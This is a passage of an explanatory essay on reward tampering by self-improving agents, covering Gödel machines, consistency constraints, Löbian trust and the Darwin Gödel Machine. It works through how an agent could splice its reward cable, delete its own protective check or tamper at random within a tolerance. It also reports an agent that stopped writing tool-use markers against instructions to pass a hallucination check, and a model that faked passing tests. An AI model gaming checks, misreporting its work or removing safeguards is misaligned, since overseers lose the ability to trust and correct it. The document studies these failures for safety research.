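This last result fits the definition better than the paper's own chess example does. In that example, Everitt and Hutter list two delusions as permitted: swapping 1 and $-1$, and always showing 0. For the lost game, $C$ gives $-1$ a probability of 2/3, but $B$ would give it 1/3 under the swap and 0 if the agent always saw 0. Both delusions therefore break the rule there, though they are harmless in the neutral position. This error doesn't affect the theorem.

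The experiment mainly checks the algebra. Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from the ten candidates and the correct delusion functions, so the agent knew exactly how every state would affect its reward.

### What has to be true of the agent's beliefs

A real agent would need a matching $B$ and $C$. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from $B$ and a few states that the designers know are untampered, such as ones in the laboratory. Each state gives one equation per possible reward, $B(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\,[u(s) = r]$, and the designers solve for the weights $C(u)$. With ten candidates and seven rewards, they need at least two states. The method requires a finite list of candidates, and the paper leaves open what happens if no set of weights fits exactly. The designers could instead start from $C$ and specify how every state distorts the reward, but then they could have the agent maximise the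 predicted inner reward and would not need the constraint.

The candidates must also score states by the right things. A candidate that scores a state by the reward that comes out of the channel is consistent with every observation, tampered or not. If this candidate has all the weight, $B$ and $C$ are equal everywhere and the constraint permits every action. A Gödel machine whose only goal is equation (1) is in this position.

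Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action is permitted. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because an action is permitted only if the two beliefs agree exactly in every state that has any chance of occurring. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk that the sensor sticks at 1, no action is permitted. They leave open whether the rule could hold approximately, or on average over states.

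They also assume that the channel stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. From this they argue that the observed reward can replace the inner reward, because the agent has no motive to tamper and the two therefore remain equal. The random generator weakens the argument, since an agent with no motive to tamper may also have no motive to avoid tampering.

Accidental corruption of the reward signal weakens this approach more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper studies an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward but cannot tell which states corrupt the signal. The agent is placed in easy environments, where it can reach any state and stay there,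 and most states are good. Even so, if $n$ states might be corrupt, its worst-case average loss per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 for ten states. A plain reward maximiser does equally badly.

This is consistent with Theorem 14, which covers an agent that foresees what the splice will do. But if an agent has only seen high rewards in the shower, its $B$ and $C$ may agree perfectly there and both be wrong.

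The 2017 paper's remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. If at most one of two states corrupts what the agent observes there, and the agent observes only the current state's reward, say 0 in the first and 1 in the second, either observation could be false. If it observes both rewards from each state and the observations agree, it can trust them. In general, it can learn a state's true reward from one state known to be safe, or by taking the majority value observed from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. The robot can't cross-check a reward that arrives only through its own cable.

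### Why the agent may want to stop learning

Over many steps, the agent's estimate of its goal will change, and it can foresee this. Suppose the robot must deliver either fuel or water and gives fuel a weight of 0.8. It can deliver 0.6 units of fuel a step or 1 unit of water. A message naming the right cargo is due, with 900 steps left after it arrives. The robot can let the message through, block it, or forge one that names water. (These numbers are also invented.)

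| What the robot does | Value by its present estimate | Value by its later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the message and delivers fuel | 432 | 432 |
| Lets the message arrive and obeys it | 381.6 | 612 |
| Forges a message naming water | 180 | 900 |

If the robot uses its present estimate, it blocks the message, just as the robot with the mistaken model blocked the update about lake water. Armstrong expected most values to lead an agent to resist their revision in this way. The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* gives a milder example, in which a delivery drone doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work and could find out for a small penalty. By the drone's present estimate, both destinations are equally good, so finding out isn't worth the penalty.

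If the robot judges its actions by its later estimate, receiving the message is worthwhile, but forging one is worth more. Everitt and Hutter's design keeps the later estimate so that learning is worthwhile, and relies on the constraint to rule out forgery. They proved this only for a single step.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extended the analysis to many steps. They warn that an agent using its present estimate might stop the updates by incapacitating the people who send them. For an agent using its later estimate, they keep the constraint in a new form called corruption detection. A policy passes if the agent's expected future belief in each candidate equals its current belief. Forging the message fails because it would raise the belief in water from 0.2 to 1. Letting the message arrive passes because the belief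 in water has a 0.2 chance of becoming 1 and otherwise becomes 0, so its expected value stays at 0.2.

Everitt and Hutter worry that sometimes no policy might pass the test. This can happen when a separate component learns the goal and the agent can predict what it will learn. Suppose the robot already knows that the message will name fuel, while the component still gives fuel a probability of 0.8. Letting the message arrive would raise that to 1, so this policy fails the test. Blocking the message passes, so the test would permit only the policy that prevents the learning it was meant to protect. As a repair, they mention comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy.

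The random generator also lets the robot tamper and still pass this test. Suppose the robot blocks the real message and forges one at random, with a 0.8 chance of naming fuel. Its expected belief doesn't change, so it passes. If it does this 100 steps before the real message is due, it becomes "certain" of its goal earlier and expects to gain 20. The formal theorem in the 2018 report has a stricter condition, which does exclude this. The condition must hold separately for every sequence of actions and observations, and a robot that is carrying water has revealed what the forged message named. But a robot that obeys the real message reveals its contents in the same way, so the stricter condition also excludes obeying the real message.

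### Adding the constraint to the target theorem

A Gödel machine could apply this constraint to its own rewrites. The following construction is a derivation and is not in any of these papers. The designers write $B$ and $C$ into the axioms and change the template that *check()* looks for, so that a proof must establish both inequality (2) and a second condition:

$$(2) \;\land\; \forall \tau > t_1\; \forall \sigma\; \forall r:\; \big[P(\sigma \text{ at } \tau \mid switchbit(t_1) = 1) > 0\big] \rightarrow \big[B(r \mid \sigma) = C(r \mid \sigma)\big].$$

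Here $\sigma$ is any situation the machine could be in at cycle $\tau$, including everything it has observed by then. The condition has to cover the rest of the machine's life because a switchprog can overwrite both the proof searcher and the template. If the condition covered only the next step, the machine could install a program that tampered on the step after that.

Under the second condition, the reward the machine expects in any situation equals the expected utility of that situation, given what the machine has learned so far. Expected reward is therefore the same quantity as $V$, so the utility axiom can stay as equation (1).

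The tampering rewrite from the worked proof now fails. It still satisfies inequality (2) (931 against 930.65). But once the cable is spliced, $B$ assigns the bits 11 a probability of 1, while $C$ assigns them less as long as some candidate scores a parked robot below the maximum. The second condition is therefore false, and the machine cannot prove it from true axioms.

The constraint can also make honest rewrites easier to justify. Suppose a rewrite takes 10 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, to install a fixed routine that honestly earns 0.8 a step, for a total of 792. Under the original template, waiting one step and then tampering could be worth 930.65, so the machine might have no valid proof for the honest rewrite. Under the new template, later rewrites can't tamper either. If there is nothing better for the searcher to find, the best alternative is to install the same routine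 one step later, which earns 791.8. That is less than 792, so the honest rewrite passes.

It would also have to pass the second condition, and on real hardware it would probably fail because a sensor could stick. A workable version needs some tolerance. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the machine must prove only that $B$ and $C$ differ by at most 0.01 on average at each step, tampering can add at most 0.01 a step, or 10 over 1,000 steps. That is much less than the 331 that tampering gains in the worked proof, but enough to decide a close comparison.

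Like the original template, the new one does not restrict what the initial policy does.

### From a constraint to learning that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, found a further weakness in tests of expected belief. They call a learning process unriggable if no policy changes the reward function the agent expects to end up with. In their example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing the colour. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

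The 2016 model excludes this case by assuming that the state alone provides no information about the true utility function. Here the coin determines both the state and the goal. The two will often be linked in this way over many steps, since whatever indicates which cargo the robot should carry may also affect how easy the job is.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the environment has already fixed. They illustrate this with a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. If the parents agree, asking either one uncovers a fact. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds, in expectation,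 if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Everitt and Hutter later took the same approach. They marked the 2018 report as superseded by their paper on reward tampering, written with colleagues. The current version of that paper does not include the consistency constraint among its design principles, but has two uninfluenceable methods instead. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the counterfactual method, the agent optimises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.

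Theorem 14 still holds under its assumptions, but they are hard to satisfy outside a one-step model. The methods that replaced the constraint have problems of their own. An agent that learns directly has an incentive to seek more informative feedback and might interrogate the user by force to get it. Its designers also have to specify how feedback depends on the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the connection. A rule that assumes a rational user does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual method doesn't require such a rule, but the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

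A Gödel machine that used direct learning would have the hidden reward function in its utility axiom and the rule for interpreting feedback among its environment axioms. If that rule treated a forged message as the user's own, the machine could validly prove that forging such a message was worthwhile.

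## A machine whose axioms protect the reward channel

The designers of a Gödel machine could leave equation (1) unchanged and try to prevent tampering through the axioms or the target theorem. The machine would still add up the reward it receives, but it would assume something different about where reward comes from, or have to prove something more before a rewrite. Schmidhuber treats the axiom set as a parameter that the designers choose, but doesn't discuss it as a defence against tampering. Except where another source is named, the arguments below are derived from his definitions and use invented numbers.

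### Leaving the cable out

The easiest approach is to leave the meter and the cable out of the axioms. The tampering proof needed a lower bound on the chance that certain outputs would hold the reward bits at 11. Axioms that don't mention the cable may not supply one, so at first the machine may be unable to prove that splicing is worthwhile.

But leaving the cable out of the axioms doesn't keep it out of $M$, the set of environments that the machine considers possible. If $M$ contains every computable environment, some have a cable that sets the reward bits when the robot presses it. Suppose the axioms give these environments a combined weight of 0.001. A deliberate one-step trial is not worthwhile at that weight, because the threshold with 1,000 steps left was about 0.0015. But the initial policy needs no proof for its moves, and the robot's arm happens to rest on the cable for 20 steps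 while it works, with the bits reading 11 at every step.

Honest work produces 11 on 60% of steps. If pressing has no effect and the steps are independent, a run of 20 has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004. The weight on "pressing works" therefore rises from 0.001 to about 0.96. The machine can do this calculation inside a proof, using Schmidhuber's memory-copying instruction, *state2theorem*, to enter the recorded bits.

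To rule this out, the designers would have to restrict $M$ to environments in which the robot's outputs affect its reward only through the task. That restriction is an assumption about the world, no longer just an omission, and it is false for a robot that can reach its own cable.

A machine that knows little about the cable also can't foresee damaging it by accident. Suppose a shortcut through some rocks would raise the robot's average reward from 0.6 to 0.7 a step, but has a 30% chance of tearing out the cable on the first trip, which would end all reward. A machine that gives almost no weight to that danger values the shortcut at about 700 and the old route at 600, so it takes the shortcut. Because the cable has only a 70% chance of surviving, the shortcut is worth about $0.7 \times 700 = 490$. To avoid this mistake, the machine would have needed to know how the cable can fail, and much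 of that knowledge would also help it plan a splice.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe the same difficulty in ordinary software. They distinguish the model gap, between the real world and the model that a proof assumes, from the requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down. In their example, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. It regenerated them when asked, which worked because the test data were predictable. Nobody had specified that the program must store the values, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of this requirement either.

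Proving that an implementation meets its requirements under the model closes neither the model gap nor the requirement gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. In the robot's case, the missing facts about the cable are a model gap, and the missing statement that reward should come only from the task is a requirement gap.

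### Reward bits that only inputs can change

In his example reward axiom, Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change bits 17 and 18. If the hardware enforces this, the machine cannot raise its reward by writing 11 into its own memory, and true axioms will not yield a proof that it can. The machine could still raise its reward through the spliced cable, because the cable delivers an external input.

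Designers now have better ways to check that software respects such a rule. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs by feeding them many generated inputs. Claude turned existing tests of this kind into formal specifications, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. These details come from a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

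One bug found along the way was a counter that could run below zero and make a decompression routine write outside its permitted memory. The same mistake in the robot's camera software could accidentally overwrite the reward bits. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to try. "No program writes to these two bits" is the same general kind of property as the ones Claude proved, so designers could plausibly prove it for a modest robot controller.

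The proof would still be about a model of the computer. РБК-Украина reports that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, and only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled version of Linux. Such a proof does not cover a memory chip that flips a bit by itself. The proof checker also has to be correct. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug that briefly led Lean, a proof checker, to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

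Even perfect enforcement leaves a gap in Schmidhuber's example. His input variable $x$ changes only after a program executes an instruction that requests a new input, whereas the worked tampering proof assumed that a new input arrives at every step. If the machine stops requesting inputs, $x$ keeps its last value, and the reward axiom adds to the total on every cycle at which the bits are 11, however old they are.

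Suppose that the bits read 11 at time $t_1$, with 1,000 steps to go, and that each 11 is again worth 1. A rewrite that never requests another input is worth 1,000. The existing code would request one at the next step and have a 0.4 chance of getting something other than 11, so continuing to run it is worth at most

$$0.6 \times 1{,}000 + 0.4 \times 999 = 999.6.$$

Inequality (2) holds if the machine can predict what the bits will be at $t_1$. The robot has tampered without touching the cable or writing to the bits. It is now blind, but under equation (1) blindness matters only if it lowers the reward.

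The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. The hardware could refresh the bits on every cycle, or the axiom could count each input only once. Schmidhuber writes that reward rises "whenever such an input equals '11'", which suggests that he intended the second version, but his formula counts cycles rather than inputs.

### When an observation contradicts an axiom

Suppose the designers include an axiom that only inputs can change the bits, but the axiom is false. It may help at first, because it implies that writing 11 into memory would have no effect, so the machine has no reason to try. Later, something other than an input changes the bits.

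1. At cycle 500, *state2theorem* copies the two bits into the proof: $s_{17:18}(500) = 00$.
2. No program requests an input during the next 20 cycles. From this and the false axiom, the machine derives $s_{17:18}(520) = 00$.
3. At cycle 510, a faulty memory chip flips both bits.
4. At cycle 520, *state2theorem* copies them again and adds $s_{17:18}(520) = 11$.
5. The proof now implies both $00 = 11$ and, by the axioms for strings, $00 \neq 11$.

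The contradiction makes every statement provable, including inequality (2) for whatever program is in *switchprog*. From $00 = 11$ we can derive "$00 = 11$ or (2)", and since $00 \neq 11$ rules out the first half, (2) follows. Adding a safety condition to the template would make no difference, because the contradiction would prove that condition too.

Nothing in this process selects for high reward, so the machine is more likely to wreck itself than to tamper successfully.

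Schmidhuber was aware that *state2theorem* could introduce inconsistencies, but he was concerned with memory that changes while a program reads it. The instruction pointer, which records the machine's place in its code, changes with every operation, including those that read it. *state2theorem* therefore first checks whether the requested bits can be read without changing, and adds nothing to the proof if they can't. This check doesn't help in the example above, because both readings are accurate and the axiom is wrong.

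The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the axiom set $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent. Here $\mathcal{A}$ may well be consistent by itself but contradict what the machine later observes. The theorem therefore needs the stronger premise that $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent with every fact *state2theorem* will ever add. The designers cannot establish this by studying $\mathcal{A}$, because those facts depend on what the hardware does.

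One remedy is to state the axiom as a probability. Schmidhuber notes that a prediction with a probability below 1 need not contradict an observation that fails to match it. If the axiom gives any attempt to write to the bits a one-in-a-million chance of success, a changed bit is improbable but doesn't contradict the axiom, so the machine can go on reasoning.

But the new axiom also gives the machine a reason to try. If an attempt takes one step, it loses 0.6 of honest reward, and success adds 0.4 on each of the $N$ remaining steps. Trying is better than never trying if the expected gain, $0.4N/1{,}000{,}000$, is greater than 0.6, so $N$ must be above 1.5 million. The robot with 1,000 steps left would therefore not try. A computer that earned reward on every cycle, at a billion cycles a second, would have reason to start hammering its own memory if it had more than 1.5 milliseconds left to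 run.

In ordinary software, people can correct a false assumption after it causes trouble. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a second, outer loop of development, in which people use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the model or the tests. Their example is a proof that a storage system survives crashes, which assumes that the device saves data when told to. If the device doesn't, engineers can find out and change the assumption. Schmidhuber's machine may also replace its axioms, but his example is replacing them with theorems that already follow from them, which doesn't remove an error. An observation can contradict a false axiom, but the machine has no procedure for deciding that it should give up the axiom rather than something else.

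### A gauge reading as proof of a full tank

The designers might instead try to connect reward to the task. Take the robot that delivers fuel to a storage tank, with a gauge that sends 11 when the tank is full, and let its utility again be the reward it receives. The designers add the axiom

$$\forall \tau:\; s_{17:18}(\tau) = 11 \;\rightarrow\; Full(\tau),$$

where $Full(\tau)$ means that the tank is full at cycle $\tau$. They also change the template, so that a proof must establish inequality (2) and show that, once any set-up is over, the tank is full at each step with a probability of at least 0.9.

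The splicing rewrite meets both conditions. It has a 95% chance of holding the bits at 11, and by the axiom the tank is full whenever they read 11, so the machine concludes that the tank will be full with a probability of at least 0.95. A rewrite that actually kept the tank full, but only on 80% of steps, would fail, so the extra requirement has made tampering easier to justify than real improvement.

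Schmidhuber's possible environment axioms include a stronger assumption of this kind, that the current input always identifies the state of the environment. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes this assumption, but it is false for any robot whose cable can carry a forged reading, because the same input can then come from a full tank or an empty one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents in the physical world, makes the general point that a program can meet a correct specification and still act unsafely when it observes the state incorrectly.

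A second sensor can turn this error into a contradiction. Suppose another axiom states that the tank is empty whenever the robot's camera shows it empty. From its axioms, the machine predicts that the camera will not show an empty tank after the splice. When the camera does show one, *state2theorem* records both sensors' readings, and the machine can prove that the tank is both full and empty. Every target theorem then follows, as with the flipped bits.

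The designers can avoid both problems by making the axiom conditional on an intact sensor:

$$\forall \tau:\; \big[s_{17:18}(\tau) = 11 \,\land\, Intact(\tau)\big] \;\rightarrow\; Full(\tau).$$

After a splice, $Intact(\tau)$ is false and the axiom implies nothing about the tank, so the rewrite no longer meets the extra requirement. This requirement is essential because the splice would still satisfy inequality (2), which does not test whether the tank is full.

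The machine also needs some way to establish $Intact(\tau)$. The designers could fit the gauge with a seal that holds down a switch, and add an axiom that the gauge is intact while the switch is closed. The robot could then tape the switch down and open the gauge. A sensor watching the switch would have the same weakness. The designers eventually have to assume something about what the robot's outputs can do to the equipment, for example that no movement of its arm can reach the gauge, and the protection depends on that assumption being true.

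### Requiring a proof that the channel stays untouched

Once the designers have written such assumptions, they can drop the tank from the template and ask directly for a proof that the machine will leave its reward channel alone. The last section added a condition to the template that compared two sets of beliefs about reward. The condition here concerns the equipment:

$$(2) \;\land\; P\big[\,Untouched(\tau) \text{ for all } \tau > t_1 \;\big|\; switchbit(t_1) = 1\,\big] \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon.$$

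Like the earlier condition, this one needs some tolerance, $\varepsilon$, for accidents such as lightning striking the gauge.

The harder choice is what "untouched" should mean.

| Definition of "untouched" | What it rules out | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every part of the channel stays in its original physical state | Splices, and any other alteration | It forbids replacing a worn cable, and the gauge's own needle has to move |
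| The number that arrives equals the number on the gauge | Splices between the gauge and the robot | The robot can interfere with the gauge itself |
| The robot stays two metres away from the gauge and the cable | Anything that requires reaching them | The robot can throw a stone, or ask an operator to adjust the gauge |
| The robot's outputs affect reward only through the fuel in the tank | All of these | The axioms have to trace every effect of every output |

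*When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that small, stable requirements such as geofences and speed limits are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. The two-metre rule is one such requirement. It would be a reasonable safeguard for a robot with a short arm and no radio, but it becomes weaker as the robot becomes more capable and gains more ways to act at a distance. The last definition is closest to what the designers want, but it is the hardest for them to write down.

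Language models can help write specifications, but the results need checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, reports that more than 90% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language are correct in form, but only 24.8% to 34.2% have the right meaning. If a designer typed "leave the reward channel alone" and got back a well-formed condition with the wrong meaning, every later proof would rely on that wrong condition. The survey also reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than the 1,000 steps in the examples here. Someone has to specify how a program should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

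The machine can also exploit the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the machine could install a policy that draws a random number and tampers one time in a hundred. The channel stays untouched with probability 0.99, so the policy is permitted, and its expected gain is about 1% of the 331 that tampering yields in the worked proof. If each rewrite gets a fresh allowance of 1%, 100 such rewrites have about a 63% chance of leading to tampering at least once. The allowance therefore has to cover the machine's whole life, and accidents have already used up some of it before the first rewrite.

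### Why the condition must cover later rewrites

This condition, like the one on beliefs, has to cover the rest of the machine's life, because a switchprog can replace the template that *check()* uses. The following example shows what could happen if the condition covered only the time until the next rewrite.

Suppose a rewrite takes one unpaid step to delete the protective condition, leaving inequality (2) as the whole template. It also leaves a finished proof for the splice in memory, so that the splice follows immediately. The first rewrite doesn't touch the cable and passes the short version of the condition. It is worth

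$$0.95 \times 979 = 930.05.$$

Doing the same thing one step later is worth $0.6 + 0.95 \times 978 = 929.7$, and never doing it is worth 600. If the machine has no better option, inequality (2) holds and the machine removes its own safeguard.

Schmidhuber's reply about bogus utility functions does not help here, because the template is not part of the utility function. Under equation (1), the protective condition has value only if it brings in reward, and here it prevents the machine from getting another 330 in reward.

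If the condition covers the machine's whole life, this two-step plan fails. The first rewrite leads to a splice, so the machine cannot prove that the channel will stay untouched. But this lifelong condition is much harder to prove for a legitimate rewrite that keeps a proof searcher, because the machine has to show that no rewrite the searcher later accepts will disturb the channel.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

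Fallenstein and Soares study this problem with a simplified two-part agent. An untrusted "suggester" proposes an action and a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. A verifier checks the proof, and if the proof is invalid, the agent takes the default action.

A person can see why this design is safe. The agent either takes the default action or has a proof that its action is at least as good, so it does at least as well as the default if the proof system proves only true statements. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent itself to be able to use this argument to justify building a successor of the same design.

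Apply the argument to the reward channel. The machine would reason that its successor will run a new program only after proving that the program leaves the channel untouched, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the channel is therefore safe. The second step runs into the Löbian obstacle. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the statement "running program $w$ leaves the channel untouched", and write $\Box\varphi(w)$ for "$\varphi(w)$ is provable from $\mathcal{A}$". The machine needs

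$$\mathcal{A} \vdash \Box\varphi(w) \rightarrow \varphi(w) \quad \text{for every program } w.$$

This only expresses confidence in the axioms that the machine already uses, but by Löb's theorem, $\mathcal{A}$ would then prove every $\varphi(w)$ outright. A machine that trusted its successor in this way could therefore prove that every program leaves the channel untouched, including the one that splices the cable. Fallenstein and Soares point out an equally absurd result in their own model, where the agent could prove that its successor's default policy is the worst possible policy.

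For example, if the machine trusts everything its successor proves, it accepts that a proof of $0 = 1$ would imply $0 = 1$. Since $0 = 1$ is false, the machine can conclude that the successor cannot prove it, which means that the successor's axioms are consistent. But the machine has the same axioms, so it has proved its own axioms consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do that only if they are inconsistent.

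Adding the missing trust as an axiom therefore removes the protection. Leaving it out is safer, but the machine can then rarely justify a successor that goes on improving itself. Under the protective condition, a fixed routine that tampers fails and one that works honestly can pass, but the machine stops looking for improvements after installing it.

Giving each successor weaker axioms allows only a limited number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising approach, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems of a certain form. Such a theorem must state that a property holds for every number $\ell$, and a computer must be able to check the property for each $\ell$. One of their examples is that the AI does not destroy the world up to time $\ell$. If the environment is computable, "for every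 $\ell$, the channel is untouched up to step $\ell$" has the same form. A machine could then pass from one theory to the next indefinitely and trust each successor's proofs about the channel.

Fallenstein and Soares do not consider a protective condition like this one. They report difficulty applying their methods to Gödel machines, largely because inequality (2) requires a proof that switching is strictly better than carrying on. The protective condition doesn't involve that comparison, so it may suit their approach better than the utility half of the template does. The theories also have to be sound, which means they prove only true statements. If the axioms wrongly state that the robot's arm cannot reach the gauge, every theory that includes them has the same error, and each machine in the sequence will rely on it.

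### A guard that the machine cannot rewrite

The designers could avoid much of this by storing *check()* and its template in memory that no switchprog can write to. Each rewrite then only needs a proof that the program it installs will leave the channel untouched until the next rewrite, because *check()* will still be there to test that one. The machine never has to prove that its successors are trustworthy, at least for the protective half of the template. If the initial policy leaves the channel alone and the axioms are true, the designers can argue from outside the machine that each later program will leave it alone too.

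A fixed guard would violate a condition Schmidhuber considers important. He writes that his optimality argument depends on there being "no unmodifiable software at all", because the machine can then improve even the code that limits its improvement. A fixed guard might check proofs slowly, and the machine could never speed it up. That seems a minor drawback, since checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, and the proof searcher could stay fully modifiable.

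The larger problem is that the guard controls only one computer. Just as Schmidhuber's machine may build itself faster hardware, the robot could build a second computer with no guard, give it control of the robot's arms, and let it splice the cable. The guard would prevent this only if the definition of "untouched" covered the actions of every machine the robot might build and the axioms were good enough to predict those actions.

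## Language-model systems that accept rewrites on a measured score

A system can also improve itself without proofs, by running each new version of its code and building on the versions that score well. Several research groups have built such systems around language models, and in at least one of them an agent got a perfect score by disabling the test. It is unclear whether any of these systems has reward as a goal, which limits what we can learn from them about a Gödel machine with equation (1).

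### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that without restrictive assumptions nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for example, might improve a coding agent or confuse the language model that runs it. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Each round has five steps:

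1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

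After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a single passage of a file instead of the whole file, and to choose the best of several attempts at a task.

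The gains carried over to a newer model that the search had never used, so they did not come only from fitting the test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

### An agent that removed the markers

The researchers also used the system to fix a fault in the agents themselves. When the context grew long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes a log in which the model made up a successful run of unit tests. The log became part of the model's context, so the agent later treated its untested code as having passed.

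To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitated a log entry would copy the markers too, so a checking function looked for them in the model's own text. On each of three tasks, an agent could score up to 1 for inventing no tool use, and up to 2 if it also used real tools throughout.

The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting a tool result from the text when no tool had run. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checking function flagged nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that this agent had not solved the underlying problem.

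The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. They traced the perfect score to the edit using the archive, which stores every change.

The agent left the checking function intact and changed its input, as the chess agent did with its false reports of won games. But it's unclear whether the model was trying to cheat. Its edit replaced the markers with a structured record of the same tool names, inputs and results, and a comment in the code describes this as a choice of format. A programmer tidying up the log might make the same change innocently. The search would favour the edit either way, because it selects by score.

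### What changes when a test replaces the proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine can tamper without first proving that tampering is worthwhile, as a Gödel machine must, because it tries edits and records their scores, and an edit may happen to tamper. Hiding the checking function would deprive a proof searcher of a premise, at least until it found out by experiment how the check worked. Hiding it gives less protection against trial-and-error search, which can find by chance an edit that defeats the check, without any theory of why the edit works.

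Testing also removes the comparison with waiting, which was the hardest part of the worked proof. There, tampering at once was worth only 0.35 more than tampering one step later. To detect that difference by running both plans, a system would need about three million trials of each, because a single run of tampering earns either 980 or nothing. But a system that selects by score would compare tampering with honest work, which earns about 600. One trial of each would put tampering ahead 95% of the time. (This calculation is not in any of the papers.)

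A measured score is also less reliable than a valid proof from true axioms. If an agent can solve 40% of tasks in general, chance alone will typically move its score on a sample of 60 by about six percentage points. The score also covers only the tasks in the test, whereas inequality (2) covers the rest of the machine's life. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has no equivalent of the Global Optimality Theorem. It partly makes up for this by keeping weaker agents in the archive, and two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

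Neither design checks how an agent got its score. A proof of (2) shows that a rewrite raises $u$, and a benchmark shows that it raised the number of passes. If interfering with the reward channel is the easiest way to raise either one, a rewrite that does so still qualifies.

The marker case would have been easier to prevent than a spliced cable, because the agent's own program produced the evidence the researchers used to judge it. If the surrounding sandbox had recorded the tool calls and supplied the markers, the agent could not have made this particular edit.

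### Later systems and their evaluators

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several successors. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. If $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, the agent's rating is

$$\text{CMP} = \frac{S}{S+F}.$$

This is a rough counterpart to the left side of inequality (2), which also counts the effects of later rewrites. It can spread the benefit of tampering to an agent's ancestors. Suppose an agent and its descendants have passed 40 of 100 tests, and a new descendant fakes its way through 50 more. The ancestor's rating rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the search will branch from it more often, although the ancestor did nothing wrong and got no better. (The numbers are invented.)

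Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite both the code that does the task and the procedure that proposes changes. Some agents gave themselves a long-term memory and a record of which changes had worked. Partly for safety, the researchers did not let agents change how they were evaluated. In the main experiments, agents also could not change how parents were chosen. The researchers hid the final test tasks but warn that this does not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search. They suggest letting agents modify their own evaluation in future work, which would remove the fixed standard that both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Schmidhuber's inequality rely on.

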